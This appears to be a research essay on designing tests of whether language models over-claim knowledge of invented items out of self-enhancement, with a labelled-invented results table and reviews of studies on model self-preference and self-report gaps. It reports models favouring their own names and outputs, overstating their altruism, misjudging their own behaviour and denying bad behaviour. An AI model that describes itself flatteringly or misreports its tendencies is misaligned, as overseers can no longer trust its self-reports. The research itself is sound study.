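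The quiz test needs a check that the quiz changed the model's opinion of its knowledge, as the easy geography quiz did in people. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Claude 3 reported much the same confidence whether their accuracy was high or low, so a hard quiz might not lower such a model's opinion of its knowledge. One solution is to give the model a single quiz of medium difficulty and tell it, at random, that it got either nine or two out of ten answers right. This also keeps the number of familiar names constant, which the human experiment did not.

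Reversing the scale is the most direct check for a response habit. Suppose the reversed version of the 0-to-6 scale swaps its labels, so that 0 means "know it very well". Following the formulas that Meyer and colleagues use for opposite statements, a model that rates a foil N on the ordinary scale and R on the reversed one has

familiarity = 3 + (N − R)/2

habit = (N + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 5, and then 1 when the scale is reversed, has a familiarity of 5 and a habit of 0. A model that answers 5 both times has a familiarity of 3, the middle of the scale, and a habit of +2, so its first answer was not good evidence that it claimed to know the foil. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for a whole questionnaire did not remove the bias from its scores. They propose reversing it for half of the items but have not tested this.

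### A worked design

The following design combines three of the tests. It pairs each of 200 invented surnames with three descriptions. If a search finds no use of the name "Orvenhall", for example, the foils might be "the Orvenhall theorem in number theory", "the Orvenhall bus depot" and "Orvenhall's lucky-number horoscopes". Using the same name for all three descriptions prevents creditable foils from having more familiar-looking names. The judges' ratings would confirm which descriptions are creditable, neutral and embarrassing. Embarrassing items should be silly rather than harmful, because the model may refuse harmful ones for safety reasons.

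The researcher combines the 600 foils with 120 real items, 40 of each type, ranging from well known to obscure. The model rates how familiar it is with each item, and how familiar an assistant of similar ability from another company would be, on both the ordinary and the reversed scale. Each question is asked in a new conversation, for a total of 720 × 2 × 2 = 2,880 questions. A foil counts as claimed only if the ratings on both scales indicate more familiarity than "never heard of it", so a model that always answers 6 claims no foils.

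The results below are invented. They give the share of foils that three models claim for themselves and attribute to the other assistant.

| Model | Whose knowledge | Creditable | Neutral | Embarrassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its own | 42% | 30% | 18% |
| A | Other assistant's | 31% | 29% | 27% |
| B | Its own | 42% | 30% | 18% |
| B | Other assistant's | 41% | 30% | 19% |
| C | Its own | 30% | 30% | 30% |
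| C | Other assistant's | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each of the three models claims 30% of the foils on average, so an ordinary over-claiming score could not distinguish them. A more useful measure is the gap between creditable and embarrassing foils in the model's ratings of itself, minus the same gap in its ratings of the other assistant. For model A this is (42 − 18) − (31 − 27) = 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32, given 200 names and independent answers. For model B the result is 2 points (−10 to 14), and for model C it is zero.

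Subtracting the other assistant's gap is necessary because a theorem named after an unknown person may be more plausible than a horoscope column, which would raise the theorem's ratings for both assistants. Only model A gives itself extra credit for items that look good to know. Model B gives the same credit to assistants in general, which is consistent with playing a knowledgeable role. Model C's claims are consistent with false recognition or presupposition, and a warning about foils would help separate the two.

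Simply comparing average ratings for oneself and for others would be harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe a theory of human overconfidence in which people know less about others than about themselves, so their estimates of others stay closer to the middle. On very hard tasks, this makes them overestimate others even more than themselves. A model that behaved this way would say that the other assistant knows more foils than it does, and would look modest because it had less information about the other assistant.

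### Signs that models favour themselves

A result like model A's would be more convincing if the same model also favoured itself in other ways. Some evidence of self-favouring exists, but none of it comes from foils.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model attached one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", to each word in a list of good and bad words. On the public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of their answers. GPT-4o showed no preference through OpenAI's programming interface, probably because it is not told there that it is ChatGPT, as it is on the chat site.

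Lehr and colleagues then assigned the models an identity. GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 94% of its answers when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. The preference also appeared for an invented model called Kingo. The models also rated job candidates and software connected with different models, and in 20 of 24 tests they gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

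This is good evidence that the label "you" causes the preference. Lehr and colleagues also argue that the preference is not role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced it, and because the models associated "me" with good words even without an assigned name. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. People generally write favourably about themselves, so a model could learn from their text to put "me" beside good words, and an instruction to be neutral might not undo that.

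Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, sometimes as the model's earlier reply and sometimes as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's, depending on how they measured it. They tested all four options for each question, so the model would not have chosen many of these answers. The effect was small for the largest Llama model when it stated its confidence in words or percentages. In the other cases the effect resembles self-enhancement, but a model may simply have learned that text in the assistant's position is usually right.

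Some results vary from model to model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical conversations, including their own. As a group, they ranked their own higher than outside judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by about 0.9 positions on average. But Claude Opus scored its own more harshly than the outside judges did.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with how they behaved. On average, they claimed 77.5% altruism and showed 65.6%, and 18 of them overstated their altruism by more than five points. This fits a flattering self-description, but one about morality, while over-claiming in people is associated with exaggerated competence.

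Questionnaires are probably a poor choice for the second measure. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were consistent, but on average they correlated only .09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. A model's score on a narcissism questionnaire may predict its behaviour just as poorly.

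The measures should also come from separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour fairly well on three tasks (a correlation of .40) when both came from the same conversation. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views. If a model describes itself flatteringly in a questionnaire and then claims to know foils later in the same conversation, it may only be staying consistent with what it has already written.

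### Self-descriptions that fit other models

A model can have a flattering self-image only if it has an image of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give reason to doubt that models do. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models behaved in ways such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking rules. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations.

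When a model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour were almost useless, with a correlation of .04. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to .24. But asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (.28), and averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked better (.35). A model's predictions from the exact questions correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

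This weakens the self-enhancement reading because a description that fits every assistant equally well is not based on knowledge of any particular one. A student who over-claims has presumably compared himself with other students and judged himself better. A model seems to draw on a general picture of AI assistants, which it could have learned from text about them. Its claim to know cholarine may reflect little more than the general idea that AI assistants know a lot of chemistry.

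A generic self-image can still be flattering. Someone who believes all graduates of his university are brilliant has a high opinion of himself, even if he has never considered how he differs from the others. Blandfort and Pawar also found a self-specific bias. On the six sets of tests where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates .15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models could see the exact questions, the difference was .09. Naming the model also raised its predicted scores on a capability test, which is closer to what over-claiming measures in people.

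Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they had seen the results, so it needs replicating. Much of the bias could come from training models to deny bad behaviour. On two of the sets, the models denied almost everything, whatever the situation. Still, the finding suggests a model can answer more favourably when the question is about "you", even if it has no special knowledge of itself. In the worked design, a flattering image of assistants in general would produce results like model B's, and an additional bias towards the self would produce results like model A's.

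### Whether self-enhancement needs a motive

Even if a researcher found model A, some would object to calling its behaviour self-enhancement. In people, the term usually suggests that they exaggerate because they want to think well of themselves or want others to. Self-deceptive enhancement depends on a belief, and impression management depends on an intention. If a model has neither, calling its answers self-enhancing adds nothing to the observation that its errors favour it, and may mislead readers into thinking the model is vain.

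Others would define self-enhancement by the pattern of answers alone. Alicke and Sedikides's wording, that people claim more than is objectively warranted, concerns the claim rather than its cause. Psychologists can't observe motives directly in people either, so they infer them from how answers change with the audience, the topic and the stakes. It would be inconsistent to accept such evidence for students but not for models. Lehr and colleagues take roughly this position, calling what their models did "self-love" while denying that the results imply sentience or a human sense of self. Okada and colleagues are more cautious and treat questionnaire scores only as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts.

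Defining self-enhancement by a pattern of responses works only if the pattern is strict enough. If any claim to know a foil counts, as the Paulhus Lab's page implies, then every hallucinated definition counts as self-enhancement and there is nothing left to test. If the definition also requires that the model give itself extra credit, and more of it for creditable items, a test could find that a model over-claims without self-enhancing.

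The two views also have different implications, which a researcher could partly test. A person who wants to feel competent and has just failed at one thing may look for credit elsewhere. If a model had something that worked like a motive, telling it that it had done badly in chemistry might lead it to claim to know more foils in history. A fixed tendency to answer questions about "you" favourably would not produce this shift. Even that shift would not show that the model wants anything, since it could have learned the behaviour from stories about people.

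### Why comparing a dozen models is weak evidence

To check whether foil claims go with other signs of self-favouring, one could correlate the two across models, as psychologists did across students. The main 2003 study found a correlation of .35 between foil claims and narcissism among 137 students, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about .19 to .49. The same correlation across 12 models would give an interval from −.28 to .77, too wide to tell whether the true correlation is negative, zero or strongly positive.

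In a real example, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) compared how often 12 models reported inventing facts about users with how often an outside judge found that they did. The correlation was a seemingly strong −.60, but the interval ran from −.90 to +.06, and the study calls the finding exploratory. If it held, the models that reported the fewest inventions would tend to be the ones that invented the most. Contreras estimates that a reasonable chance of confirming a true correlation of .40 would require about 50 models, twice as many as he had.

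Those calculations assume that the models are unrelated, but many share training data and methods. If a developer trains three sizes of a model to admit ignorance and describe themselves modestly, all three will score low on both measures. The three points on the graph will then reflect one training decision that has nothing to do with whether a flattering self-image causes foil claims.

A shared response habit could produce the same result. A model that tends to choose high numbers will rate foils as familiar and agree that it would make a great leader. Meyer and colleagues found that models seemed less consistent on questionnaires with a larger share of reversed items (a correlation of −.95 across 29 scales and tasks). Two measures with few reversed items could therefore correlate strongly across models that have no view of themselves.

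Experiments on a single model avoid most of these problems. Using Lehr and colleagues' method, a researcher could tell the same model that it is assistant X in some conversations and assistant Y in others, and have it rate both assistants' familiarity with the foils each time. If the model gave the extra credit for creditable foils to whichever assistant it was told it was, and was also more confident in that assistant's answers, the assigned identity would be the cause of both effects. The comparison would use hundreds of foils instead of a dozen models. The result would apply only to the model tested, but repeating the experiment on models from several developers would show whether it was more general.
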